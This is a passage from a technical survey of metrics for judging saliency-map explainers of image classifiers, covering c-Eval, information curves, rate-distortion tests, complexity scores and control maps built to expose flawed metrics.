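The first feature has 16/25 of the total squared weight, so s = 0.64 and C = 1/0.6 = 1.67. For C to reach 2, s must be 0.75. If an explainer froze a tenth of the pixels and they had average importance, s would be 0.1 and C would be 1.05.

The input's values affect the c-Eval formula only through the margin. Suppose the first feature has a value of 0.1 and the second a value of 2. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives them importances of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and 3 × 2 = 6, because the second contributed far more to the score. c-Eval still ranks the first higher, because the model is more sensitive to it. Both rankings are correct, since contribution and sensitivity are different quantities. In a linear model, c-Eval agrees with plain gradients, which makes it similar to the one-level changes of Nieradzik and colleagues.

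### Approximating the smallest change

Nobody has a practical way to find the exact minimum for a large neural network. Vu and colleagues approximate it with methods for generating adversarial images, modified to leave the frozen features unchanged. Any change that alters the model's prediction is at least as large as the true minimum, so the reported c-Eval is an upper bound.

c-Eval uses three such methods, called attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a change δ that minimises the size of δ plus a penalty for leaving the label unchanged. The gradient-sign attack, which Nieradzik and colleagues also use to produce their one-level changes, shifts every unfrozen pixel's value by the same amount. The iterative gradient attack follows the gradient in many small steps.

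The choice of attack can reverse a ranking. Suppose a linear model has weights 5, 3, 3 and 0.5 and a margin of 10. Explanation A freezes the features with weights 5 and 0.5, and Explanation B freezes the two with weight 3. The exact scores are 10/√18 = 2.36 for A and 10/√25.25 = 1.99 for B, so A is better. The gradient-sign attack changes the two remaining features equally. Against A, it needs a change of 10/6 = 1.67 in each, for a total size of 2.36. Against B, it needs 10/5.5 = 1.82 in each, for a total size of 2.57. B now appears better because half of the attack's change goes to the feature with weight 0.5, which has little effect on the output.

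Vu and colleagues leave the search for the best attack to others, but they suggest that even imperfect attacks give reasonable scores. They found similar patterns with the gradient-sign and iterative attacks, but the size of the ratios depends heavily on the attack. On one set of photographs, the plotted values range up to about 5 with the gradient-sign attack and about 2 with the iterative attack. Researchers can therefore compare c-Eval scores only if they come from the same attack.

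Vu and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph that Inception-v3 classified as a Bernese mountain dog. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, a LIME explanation covering about 10% of the pixels had a c-Eval of 0.6297, and a dummy explanation, made by freezing a square of the same size in the centre of the image, had 0.6154. They regard LIME's higher score as the expected result, but it is only 2.3% higher. This one image is weak evidence for either LIME or c-Eval, because the square does not depend on the model and the attack does not guarantee the exact minimum perturbation.

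### The c-Eval plot

The restriction to equal sizes is inconvenient when nobody knows how large an explanation should be. Vu and colleagues therefore also plot c-Eval against the number of frozen features. The explainer's top feature comes first, then its top two, and so on. In the linear example, three different orders give these curves:

| Order of features | None frozen | One frozen | Two frozen | Three frozen |
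|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, second, third | 2.00 | 3.33 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Second, first, third | 2.00 | 2.50 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Third, first, second | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.33 | ∞ |

All curves start at the same value, and the curve for a better order rises earlier. The curves for the first two orders reach infinity after two features, because the only feature left to change has no effect on the model's output. The area under the whole curve would be infinite for every explainer, so a ranking has to use a fixed number of features or stop the curve early.

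To test the plot, Vu and colleagues divided the dog photograph into 100 segments and explained the prediction with LIME, using 100, 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 samples. More samples gave higher curves, as expected, since they should bring LIME's weights closer to their final values. The curves for 4,000 and 10,000 samples differed little, which suggests the extra computation was hardly worthwhile. With 1,000 samples, the curve gained little after about 20 segments, so Vu and colleagues consider 20 enough for that explanation.

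This is useful for choosing settings for one explainer. It gives less support for ranking different explainers, because a fully converged LIME explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. The experiment also uses only one photograph.

### Ranking explainers with c-Eval

The main experiment used two existing classifiers and 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Vu and colleagues tested eight explainers: SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and plain gradients. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for an input with its activity for a reference input, and Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Each explanation consisted of 10% of the pixels, about 78 of the 784 in a digit.

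Vu and colleagues investigated why SHAP had an exceptionally high c-Eval. They found that, for an image of a 4, only SHAP marked the black gap at the top of the digit. If those pixels were white, the digit would look like a 9, so freezing them blocks an easy way of changing the prediction. Marking the gap could not improve SHAP's score on a deletion curve with a black fill, because the pixels are already black.

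SHAP also did very well on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and on 700 larger ones from the object dataset Caltech101. For Caltech101, Vu and colleagues used a VGG19 network and froze segments covering about 20% of each image. They chose the segments by total importance instead of the average importance that IROF uses, so larger segments had an advantage.

| Dataset | Reported order |
|---|---|
| MNIST | SHAP stands out; the order of the gradient-based explainers largely matches an earlier pixel-erasing test |
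| CIFAR-10 | SHAP again scores very high; Grad-CAM has only four regions to choose from |
| Caltech101 | SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM do better than DeepLIFT, as expected |

Grad-CAM ranked higher on VGG19 than on the CIFAR-10 network, where it has only four regions and can't mark anything small. VGG19 has a finer grid. DeepLIFT did worse on the photographs than on the digits. Vu and colleagues had copied its settings from the original code for the digits but had not tuned its reference input for the photographs, so its lower score there may reflect the settings more than the method.

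Plain gradients are expected to do poorly on MNIST, yet Vu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that many modern classifiers have nearly linear boundaries between classes. These two claims seem at odds, because picking the largest gradients gives the best possible c-Eval for an exactly linear model with two classes. The difference could arise because a plain gradient usually explains one class score, while c-Eval depends on the gap between two classes. Choosing only the highest positive values would also miss pixels with large negative ones. Another possibility is that the boundaries curve more than the experiments suggest.

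Since c-Eval relies on adversarial changes, Vu and colleagues also tested it on networks trained to resist them. They trained three small networks on MNIST, one normally and two with adversarial images of different strengths. All three classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. The iterative attack still found a successful change for all 4,000 images, because c-Eval doesn't limit the size of the change. The c-Eval scores of LIME explanations correlated strongly between the normal and the resistant networks. Part of this correlation may come from the images, since a clearly written digit is probably hard to change in any network. The experiment used only LIME, so it does not show whether the networks would rank several explainers in the same order.

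### Do the rankings match human judgements?

Vu and colleagues support c-Eval by comparing its results with earlier findings about the explainers, including experiments with people. The expected order comes from such experiments for only one of the 28 pairs among the eight explainers. That is the prediction that SHAP should beat LIME, which they take from Lundberg and Lee, who had tested explanations on human participants.

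The expected order of the gradient-based explainers comes from DeepLIFT's evaluation, which involved no people. It erased pixels to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, and measured the change in the model's relative score for the two classes. On images of 4, 8 and 9, c-Eval ranked the explainers in the same order as this test, except for DeepLIFT's position on 4 and 8. The agreement shows that two perturbation tests give similar results on MNIST, but they could still share the same errors.

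Other expectations come from how the explainers work, such as Grad-CAM's use of a coarse grid. These are reasonable but easier to meet, because a low Grad-CAM score on digits and a high one on photographs both count as confirmation.

Even a full match with human rankings would mainly be evidence of plausibility. The same applies to Vu and colleagues' finding that explanations containing the essential parts of the object usually had a high c-Eval, especially on Caltech101. A stronger check would use a model whose important features are known in advance.

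### What c-Eval costs

Vu and colleagues argue that c-Eval is efficient because each evaluation needs only one altered image, while AOPC needs many random ones to give a stable result. But finding that one image can take many passes through the network, depending on the attack.

The gradient-sign attack needs only one backward pass per image, which all explainers can share because the gradient at the original image does not depend on what is frozen. With ten step sizes tried for each explanation, scoring 8 explainers on 1,000 images then takes 80,000 forward passes, half as many as a deletion curve with 20 steps. An iterative attack with 100 steps would take 800,000 forward and backward passes, because each frozen set leads to a different path. Repeating the iterative attack at 20 sizes for a c-Eval plot would take 16 million. All of these attacks need access to the network's gradients, whereas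 deletion curves and IROF need only its outputs.

Few researchers seem to have adopted c-Eval. The New Jersey Institute of Technology, where one of c-Eval's developers works, lists seven citations for the paper by Vu and colleagues, so there is little independent evidence about the method's rankings.

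## Curves plotted against information content

Deletion curves, insertion curves and c-Eval plots all count pixels or segments on the horizontal axis, regardless of how much information each one contains. A hundred pixels of clear sky contain little more than one shade of blue, while a hundred pixels of an eye include the pupil, iris and lashes. Restoring either set moves an insertion curve the same distance along the axis, although the sky adds far less of the picture's content.

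Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, point out that a sketch of a cat is easy to recognise, while a patch of fur with the same number of pixels is not. They also object that counting pixels disadvantages explainers that highlight connected regions. A scattered map that restores 5% of the pixels as specks across the photograph gives the model a coarse view of the whole scene, whereas a compact map with the same number of pixels gives it one sharp patch.

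### Performance information curves

Kapishnikov and colleagues replace the pixel count with an estimate of how much information the altered image contains. Their performance information curves take five steps:

1. Blur the whole image.
2. Restore the original pixels that the explainer ranks highest, and repeat this for larger and larger shares of the image.
3. Compress each altered image with WebP, an image format used here without loss of detail, and divide its file size by that of the compressed original. The ratio is the information level.
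4. Run the unchanged model on each altered image.
5. Sort the altered images from the whole dataset into bins by information level, and plot the model's performance in each bin.

File size stands in for entropy, a measure of information that nobody can compute exactly for photographs. A compressor needs few bytes for content that it can predict from neighbouring pixels, such as sky, and many bytes for irregular detail. The information level of an altered image x̃ made from an original x is

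$$I(\tilde{x}) = \frac{size(\tilde{x})}{size(x)}$$

The accuracy information curve (AIC) plots the share of correct predictions in each bin. The softmax information curve (SIC) plots the median ratio of the class probability to its original value:

$$AIC_b = \frac{1}{|B_b|}\sum_{\tilde{x}\in B_b}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{label}(\tilde{x}) = y\right]$$

$$SIC_b = \underset{\tilde{x}\in B_b}{\mathrm{median}}\;\frac{p(\tilde{x})}{p(x)}$$

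Here B_b is the set of altered images in bin b, y is the correct class, p is the model's probability for the class it first predicted, and **1** equals 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A larger area is better for both curves.

In an ordinary insertion curve, every photograph contributes to every point. With binning, a photograph contributes only to the bins where its altered versions fall, so the same bin can contain different photographs for different explainers.

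### A row of sixteen pixels

A very simple compressor shows how different maps compare on this axis. Suppose an image is a single row of 16 pixels. The first eight are sky, all with brightness 9, and the other eight belong to an eye, with brightness 1, 7, 2, 8, 1, 6, 3 and 7. Blurring turns the row into an even grey of 5. The compressor stores each run of equal neighbours as one entry, so the original takes nine entries, one for the sky and eight for the eye.

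| Restored pixels | Share of pixels | Entries | Information level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Four adjacent sky pixels | 0.25 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Every other sky pixel | 0.25 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Four adjacent eye pixels | 0.25 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Every other eye pixel | 0.25 | 9 | 1.00 |

All four maps are at 0.25 on an axis that counts pixels. On the information axis, the adjacent eye pixels are further right than the adjacent sky pixels, as intended. But scattering the pixels has a larger effect than changing their content, because the compressor also stores the grey gaps between them.

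Suppose the model recovers half its original probability from either set of eye pixels. The compact map's curve then reaches 0.5 at an information level of 0.67, while the scattered map's curve reaches it at 1.00. The compact map has the larger area under its curve, although both maps restored the same number of pixels with the same effect. A fifth isolated pixel can push the level above 1, since the altered row then takes more entries than the original. WebP predicts pixels in more sophisticated ways, but it also compresses sharp specks in a smooth blur poorly.

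### Areas for XRAI and its rivals

Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced the curves together with XRAI, an explainer that ranks regions. XRAI divides the image into segments six times, at different scales, and widens each segment by 5 pixels to include the edges around it. It then computes Integrated Gradients with both a black and a white baseline. With a black baseline alone, a black pixel always gets zero attribution, as in the earlier crow example. With both, every pixel's distances from the two baselines add up to the same total. Finally, XRAI builds a mask by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest importance per unit of area.

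They measured the areas on ImageNet validation images for two networks.

| Explainer or control | ResNet50, SIC | ResNet50, AIC | Inception, SIC | Inception, AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated Gradients, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
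| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Plain gradients | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

On ResNet50, Grad-CAM has a larger SIC area than XRAI and an almost equal AIC area, although the paper claims that XRAI outperforms all the other methods. Both have much larger areas than the remaining methods. On ResNet50, gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, does worse than a random order. The edge detector has a larger AIC area there than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

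### Do information curves favour regions?

XRAI starts from the same pixel attributions as Integrated Gradients with two baselines and only pools them over segments. Pooling raises the area under the SIC from 0.575 to 0.749 on ResNet50 and from 0.601 to 0.720 on Inception. The segments come from the colours in the photograph, so they contain no information about the model.

One explanation is that pooling removes noise. Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed functions of two pixels that peak sharply at the input, so changing either pixel lowers the output steeply. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels zero importance, depending on how the function behaved far from the peak, but the sum of their importances stayed correct. Attributions to regions may therefore be more faithful than attributions to the single pixels in them. The other explanation is that regions compress better,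 which moves their curves to the left whether or not the regions matter to the model.

The areas can't distinguish between these explanations. A random order of whole segments would help by showing how much an uninformative map gains from being compact. The random order in the table presumably ranks single pixels, so it has the full disadvantage of being scattered.

Kapishnikov and colleagues justify the new axis partly by arguing that cluttered displays are harder for people to take in, so a measure should not reward grainy maps. That is a reason to prefer simple maps, but it is not evidence about what the model used. The area under an information curve therefore combines faithfulness with map complexity, and a researcher interested in faithfulness alone should also plot the results against the number of pixels.

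### The same images on another axis

In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) computed information curves for eleven networks, using 33,000 to 39,000 ImageNet photographs for each. They blurred the images with a radius of 20 pixels, restored pixels at 25 thresholds and sorted the results into 100 bins. They then repeated the test with multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM) on the horizontal axis. MS-SSIM compares the altered image with the original at several levels of detail and equals 1 when the two are identical.

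Three of the explainers differ only in the path along which they accumulate gradients. Integrated Gradients (IG) follows a straight line from a black image to the input image, Guided IG avoids steep gradients, and Blur IG gradually sharpens a blurred copy of the input. The table gives the area under the AIC for four of the networks.

| Network | IG, file size | Guided IG, file size | Blur IG, file size | IG, MS-SSIM | Guided IG, MS-SSIM | Blur IG, MS-SSIM |
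|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.161 | 0.141 | 0.192 | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.216 |
| ResNet101 | 0.177 | 0.163 | 0.198 | 0.235 | 0.243 | 0.215 |
| VGG16 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.181 | 0.205 | 0.212 | 0.204 |
| Xception | 0.238 | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.281 | 0.293 | 0.284 |

Blur IG has the largest area of the three methods on all eleven networks when the axis is file size, but Guided IG has the largest on all eleven when the axis is MS-SSIM. On six of the networks, switching to MS-SSIM reverses the order of all three. SIC also ranks Blur IG first with file size and Guided IG first with MS-SSIM. Both versions alter the images in the same way, so the change comes entirely from the images' positions on the axis.

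Blur IG loses when the test uses MS-SSIM, even though the test still starts from the same blurred image. Its win is therefore probably not explained by its path also starting from a blurred image. Perhaps its maps restore pixels that compress well. On an ordinary insertion curve with a black background, Blur IG came last of the three on every network.

Larger differences between explainers remain whether the axis is file size or MS-SSIM. Yang and colleagues designed IDGI to remove noise from Integrated Gradients and similar explainers by keeping only the part of each step that follows the gradient. On DenseNet121, it raised the AIC area of Integrated Gradients from 0.161 to 0.300 with file size and from 0.229 to 0.305 with MS-SSIM. It improved all three explainers on all eleven networks with either axis, and plain gradients always came last.

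### Bins, blur and the compressor

Yang and colleagues proposed MS-SSIM because few altered images have a very low information level, which makes the left end of the curve erratic. If a bin holds 10 images and accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 images. Wider bins would reduce this noise but hide the steepest part of the curve. MS-SSIM spreads the images more evenly, and the curves are visibly smoother. The area under a smoother curve is more stable, but that doesn't establish which of the two axes gives the right ranking.

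The blur radius also affects this end of the curve, because it sets the file size of the blurred image and therefore where the curve begins. Choosing the radius involves the trade-off that Brocki and Chung described between leaving too much information in the image and adding artefacts.

Areas under these curves depend on settings such as the blur radius and the number of bins, so only comparisons within one setup are meaningful. For Integrated Gradients with a black baseline on a ResNet50, Kapishnikov and colleagues report an SIC area of 0.515 and Yang and colleagues report 0.077. The XRAI paper links to its code but does not state a blur radius or a number of bins, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from either.

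Rahman, Lewis and Plis (2022), in *Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients*, did without a compressor and computed the entropy of the altered image directly, after converting it to shades of grey. The usual formula for this is

$$H = -\sum_g q_g \log_2 q_g$$

where q_g is the share of pixels with grey level g. If they used it, the axis no longer depends on where the pixels lie. In the row of 16 pixels, both sky maps produce twelve grey pixels and four bright ones, for an entropy of 0.81 bits, whether the bright ones are adjacent or not. The four adjacent eye pixels give 1.31 bits. This version therefore keeps the distinction between sky and eye and removes the penalty for scattered maps.

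| Explainer or control | Inception v3, SIC | Inception v3, AIC | ResNet101, SIC | ResNet101, AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGIG | 0.576 | 0.523 | 0.469 | 0.472 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.409 | 0.415 | 0.315 | 0.361 |
| Plain gradients | 0.337 | 0.364 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Edge detector | 0.384 | 0.394 | 0.355 | 0.404 |
| Random order | 0.201 | 0.241 | 0.189 | 0.258 |

Rahman and colleagues' own explainer, GGIG, looks for the largest gradient at each pixel while nudging points along the path towards a higher class score. On ResNet101, the edge detector beats Integrated Gradients on both curves. Rahman and colleagues left out Integrated Gradients' usual multiplication by the difference between the image and the baseline, so this result may not hold for the standard version.

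The curves take little compute whichever axis is used. Scoring 8 explainers on 1,000 images at 25 thresholds takes 200,000 forward passes, plus one compression or comparison for each altered image.

### Rate-distortion curves

Engineers who design compression formats describe the trade-off between file size and error with a rate-distortion curve. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, apply the idea to explanations. If a sender could transmit only a limited number of pixels from a photograph, and the recipient filled in the rest with random values and ran the classifier, the best pixels to send would be those that kept the classifier's output close to the original, whatever the random values were.

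The distortion of a set S of fixed pixels is

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\right)^2\right]$$

where Φ is the classifier's score, y equals the image x on the pixels in S and is random elsewhere, and E stands for the average over the random values. To test an explainer, a program starts with a completely random image, fixes the original pixels in order of importance and plots the distortion after each step. A good order makes the distortion fall quickly.

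Suppose the original score is 0.9 and, with some pixels fixed, half the random fills give 0.9 and the other half give 0.5. The distortion is ½ × (0 + 0.16)/2 = 0.04. If every fill gave 0.7 instead, the average score would be the same but the distortion would be only ½ × 0.04 = 0.02. An insertion curve averaged over random fills would have the same value in both cases, but the distortion is higher when the output varies with the fill. The distortion also increases when the score rises above the original.

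Macdonald and colleagues drew the random values from a normal distribution fitted to the training images. They compared their own explainer, Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE), with LRP, the closely related deep Taylor decomposition, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, SHAP and LIME. They used 50 images from each of two datasets for the test.

| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | Random fills per image | Result |
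|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 99% | 512 | Distortion falls fastest for RDE |
| STL-10 | VGG16 | 93.5% | 64 | RDE falls fastest at first, but other explainers have lower distortion at some higher rates |

They explain the STL-10 result by noting that RDE marks only a few pixels and leaves the rest in no useful order. RDE also has an advantage on this test because it chooses pixels by minimising a combination of their number and the distortion, which the test measures. In *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021) later addressed the weakness at higher rates by averaging solutions for several numbers of pixels or by optimising the order itself. Both versions did better than the original RDE on the test.

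Nobody can say in general how close an explainer comes to the best possible curve. Macdonald and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find the smallest sufficient set of features, or even a useful approximation of it, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof covers the worst case, so particular networks may be easier. The curve for a given feature order can be measured, but with 64 fills, 20 steps, 8 explainers and 1,000 images, this takes about 10 million passes through the network, compared with 160,000 for a deletion curve.

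Despite the name, the rate in this test is a number of pixels. A pixel of sky counts as much as a pixel of an eye, so the test does not solve the problem that led to the information axis. The model also receives noise as input for much of the curve, which makes the images at least as unfamiliar as those with black patches.

### Map complexity as a separate number

Map complexity can be measured on its own instead of through the axis of a curve. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as the entropy of the importance values. They first turn the values into shares of the total, ignoring their signs:

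$$P_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad complexity = -\sum_i P_i \ln P_i$$

where a_i is the importance of feature i. With four features and shares of (1, 0, 0, 0), the only nonzero term is −1 × ln 1, so the complexity is 0, the lowest possible value. With shares of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), it is −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = ln 4, or about 1.39, the highest possible value for four features. Bhatt and colleagues prefer low complexity because people can take in only a limited number of features at once.

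The score needs no model passes and does not measure faithfulness, so a map that marks one random pixel has a complexity of 0. A faithful map may be complex if the model used many features. Averaging explainers, which lowered the expected error in Rieger and Hansen's work, can also make maps more complex. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, maps with values (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a complexity of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has a complexity of ln 2, the highest possible for two features.

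The formula also ignores location. It adds up one term per feature, so moving the values to other pixels leaves the sum unchanged. A hundred equally important pixels have a complexity of ln 100, or 4.61, whether they form a square or are scattered across the image, although a viewer would find the square far easier to read. The compressed file sizes that Samek and colleagues used for heat maps do reflect this difference, because compressors exploit similarity between neighbouring values.

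### Measuring compactness with a spanning tree

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a score that depends on where the important pixels lie. Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C) keeps the 20% of pixels with the largest absolute values and treats them as points. It then measures two things: the area of the convex hull, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points, and the length of the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of lines that connects them. The score is

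$$MST\text{-}C = C \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{A_{hull}}} \cdot \frac{|V|}{L_T}$$

where A_hull is the area of the hull, |V| is the number of points, L_T is the length of the tree, and C is the diagonal of the image, about 317 pixels for an image of 224 by 224. Higher scores mean more compact maps. Three arrangements of a hundred equally important pixels show the effect, leaving out the 20% rule for simplicity.

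| Arrangement | Entropy | √A_hull | Tree length | MST-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block of 10 by 10 | 4.61 | 9 | 99 | 35.6 |
| Two blocks of 5 by 10, 100 pixels apart | 4.61 | 31.2 | 198 | 5.1 |
| Single pixels on a grid, 20 apart | 4.61 | 180 | 1,980 | 0.09 |

The second row shows why the score should not be read as a measure of quality. If a photograph contains two goldfish and the model uses both, the correct map has two blocks and scores much lower than a map of one fish.

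Mesgari and colleagues tested MST-C on 250 images from PASCAL VOC. Grad-CAM averaged 265 on a ResNet34 and 198 on VGG16, while Integrated Gradients averaged 116 and 118. The published averages seem to include a factor of 100 that isn't in the formula, but this doesn't affect comparisons between them. MST-C generally rises as entropy falls, but it can distinguish maps that score the same on other measures. Effective complexity, for instance, is the number of pixels above a small threshold. Two maps from a version of LRP had counts of 50,172 and 50,176 out of 50,176 pixels, but their MST-C scores were 161 and 125.

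MST-C showed no consistent correlation with ROAD, the deletion test that fills deleted regions from their surroundings, so a compact map can be faithful or unfaithful. The score also favours blobs. When LRP maps were made coarser step by step, MST-C peaked well after the maps looked best to the researchers. They didn't test the score on people, so its link to legibility rests on their own judgement and on earlier research.

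MST-C needs no model passes, but it takes about 2.5 seconds per map. Scoring 8 explainers on 1,000 images, one map at a time, would take about five and a half hours.

### The trade-off between smooth and faithful maps

Many explainers produce simpler maps by smoothing the gradients, and the smoothing may remove something the model used. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to measure both sides of this trade-off in the same unit. Their measure of complexity is the expected frequency (EF), the average rate at which a map's values fluctuate across the image:

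$$EF(e) = \int \omega\, S_e(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Here ω is a spatial frequency and S_e(ω) is the share of the variation in map e at that frequency. EF is higher for grainy maps than for smooth ones. Unlike entropy, EF depends on how the values are arranged.

Their measure of unfaithfulness is the explanation gap. They regard an explainer such as SmoothGrad as giving the exact gradients of a smoother substitute for the model, and they estimate how far the substitute is from the original by the change in EF:

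$$\Delta EF(e) = \left|EF(\nabla f) - EF(e)\right|$$

where ∇f is the map of plain gradients. Plain gradients have a gap of zero by definition.

Most image networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and so has a sharp bend at zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained otherwise identical networks with a smooth version of ReLU. The table gives their results, multiplied by 10,000, on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

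| Explainer | EF, ReLU network | Gap, ReLU network | EF, rounded network | Gap, rounded network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

For the ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowers the complexity by about a quarter and produces the largest gap. Rounding the function halves the complexity of plain gradients and produces no gap. So some of the apparent noise in gradient maps is a real property of ReLU networks, and a designer can reduce it before training. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network, because the rounded network is a different model.

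The gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. It compares only the average frequency of two maps, so shifting a map sideways, away from the object, leaves the gap almost unchanged. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means a map can have a gap of zero and still mark the wrong pixels. The definition also makes plain gradients perfectly faithful, although Sundararajan and colleagues had shown that a gradient can be zero for a feature that determined the output.

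Grad-CAM scores very differently on these measures. On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, it has the largest explanation gap of the seven explainers that Mehrpanah and colleagues tested, 0.130 compared with 0.017 for SmoothGrad. But in the XRAI experiments, it had the largest area under the SIC curve on a ResNet50. Its coarse maps lower its score when they are compared with the fine detail of the gradients, but probably raise it when the curve is plotted against file size.

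## Tests with uninformative maps and known answers

An evaluation curve ranks explainers whether or not it measures faithfulness, so researchers can test the curve on maps whose quality they already know. One test uses control maps made without using the model, such as random noise or a fixed blob in the middle of the image. A sound measure of faithfulness should rank these last. Another test uses a task designed so that the important features are known, and a sound measure should rank explainers that find those features above those that don't.

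Testing a metric with control maps takes little compute. Scoring three control maps for each of 1,000 images in 20 steps adds 60,000 forward passes, and generating the maps adds almost nothing. A metric is also unlikely to pass by luck, since a random ordering of nine explainers and three controls puts the controls in the bottom three places only once in 220 times. But a metric that passes may still rank the nine explainers wrongly.

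A control map can also be right by accident. Most photographs show their subject near the middle, so a central blob often covers it. If deleting the blob lowers the model's score, those pixels did matter, and the curve cannot show that the map was made without using the model.

### Fourteen metrics and three dummy maps

Stassin and colleagues ran their fill-value tests as part of a 2023 comparison of 14 metrics. The nine explainers were Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, RISE, Grad-CAM and four relatives of Grad-CAM. The three control maps, which they call dummy methods, were a random value for every pixel, a Sobel edge filter and a centred Gaussian blob. The comparison covered ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on the same 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and another ResNet-50 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images.

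Only six of the metrics measure faithfulness. The others measure properties on which a dummy may rightly rank well. For example, robustness metrics measure how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, so a fixed blob scores well because it never changes.

| Family | Metrics | Expected ranks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 6 | Poor for all three dummies | No metric achieved this on every network and dataset |
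| Complexity | 3 | Poor for the large blob | As expected |
| Robustness | 3 | Good for the blob, poor for noise and edges | Two as expected; the third ranked the edge filter among the best |
| Randomisation | 2 | Poor for the blob and the edge filter | As expected, but random noise ranked well |

Randomisation metrics measure whether a map changes when the model's weights are scrambled or the map is computed for a different class. A map of random noise passes because it is different every time it is generated.

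Stassin and colleagues plotted average ranks and did not count how often each dummy came last, but the failures they describe are serious. On ResNet-50, the random map ranked well under both Pixel Flipping, the ordinary deletion curve, and Selectivity, which deletes square patches. Under one of the monotonicity metrics, which test whether adding more important features keeps raising the model's confidence, the blob ranked best on one dataset and worst on another. On VGG-16, all the explainers had very similar average ranks.

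The result for Selectivity is surprising because its scores had barely depended on the fill value, and it shows that a metric can be stable without being valid. It probably occurred because scattered holes disrupt the model more than compact ones, as they probably did in Rieger and Hansen's tests on single pixels.

### A half-value map that looks like a good explanation

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) constructs control maps to exploit particular metrics. CAMs, or class activation maps, are the family of explainers that includes Grad-CAM. One of the metrics, Average Drop, multiplies each pixel of the image by its value in the map, between 0 and 1, and measures how much confidence the model loses. A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score.

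An earlier composite score, ADCC, was supposed to prevent this by combining Average Drop with complexity and coherency. Complexity is the average value in the map, so a map of all ones does badly. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map that the explainer computes from the masked image. ADCC combines the three with a harmonic mean, so doing badly on any one of them gives a low score.

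The map that defeats ADCC gives almost every pixel a value of 0.5, with one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Applying it to a photograph mostly darkens the image, so the model may still recognise it. The map's complexity is only 0.5, and its coherency is perfect if the two odd pixels stay in place, because the map for the darkened photograph is then identical to the original map. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, its Average Drop and ADCC scores were comparable to those of real explainers.

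Domeniconi and colleagues propose replacing Average Drop with ROAD, the deletion test that fills holes from their surroundings. Their version subtracts the model's confidence after removing the most important pixels from its confidence after removing the least important ones, and averages the difference over four removal levels. The new score is called ARCC:

$$ARCC = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{Coherency}+\frac{1}{1-Complexity}+\frac{1}{ROAD}}$$

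With nearly all pixels tied, the half-value map has no meaningful order, so its ROAD score is close to zero. Hypothetical values show the effect:

| Map | Coherency | 1 − complexity | 1 − Average Drop | ROAD | ADCC | ARCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reasonable heat map | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The half-value map | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.06 |

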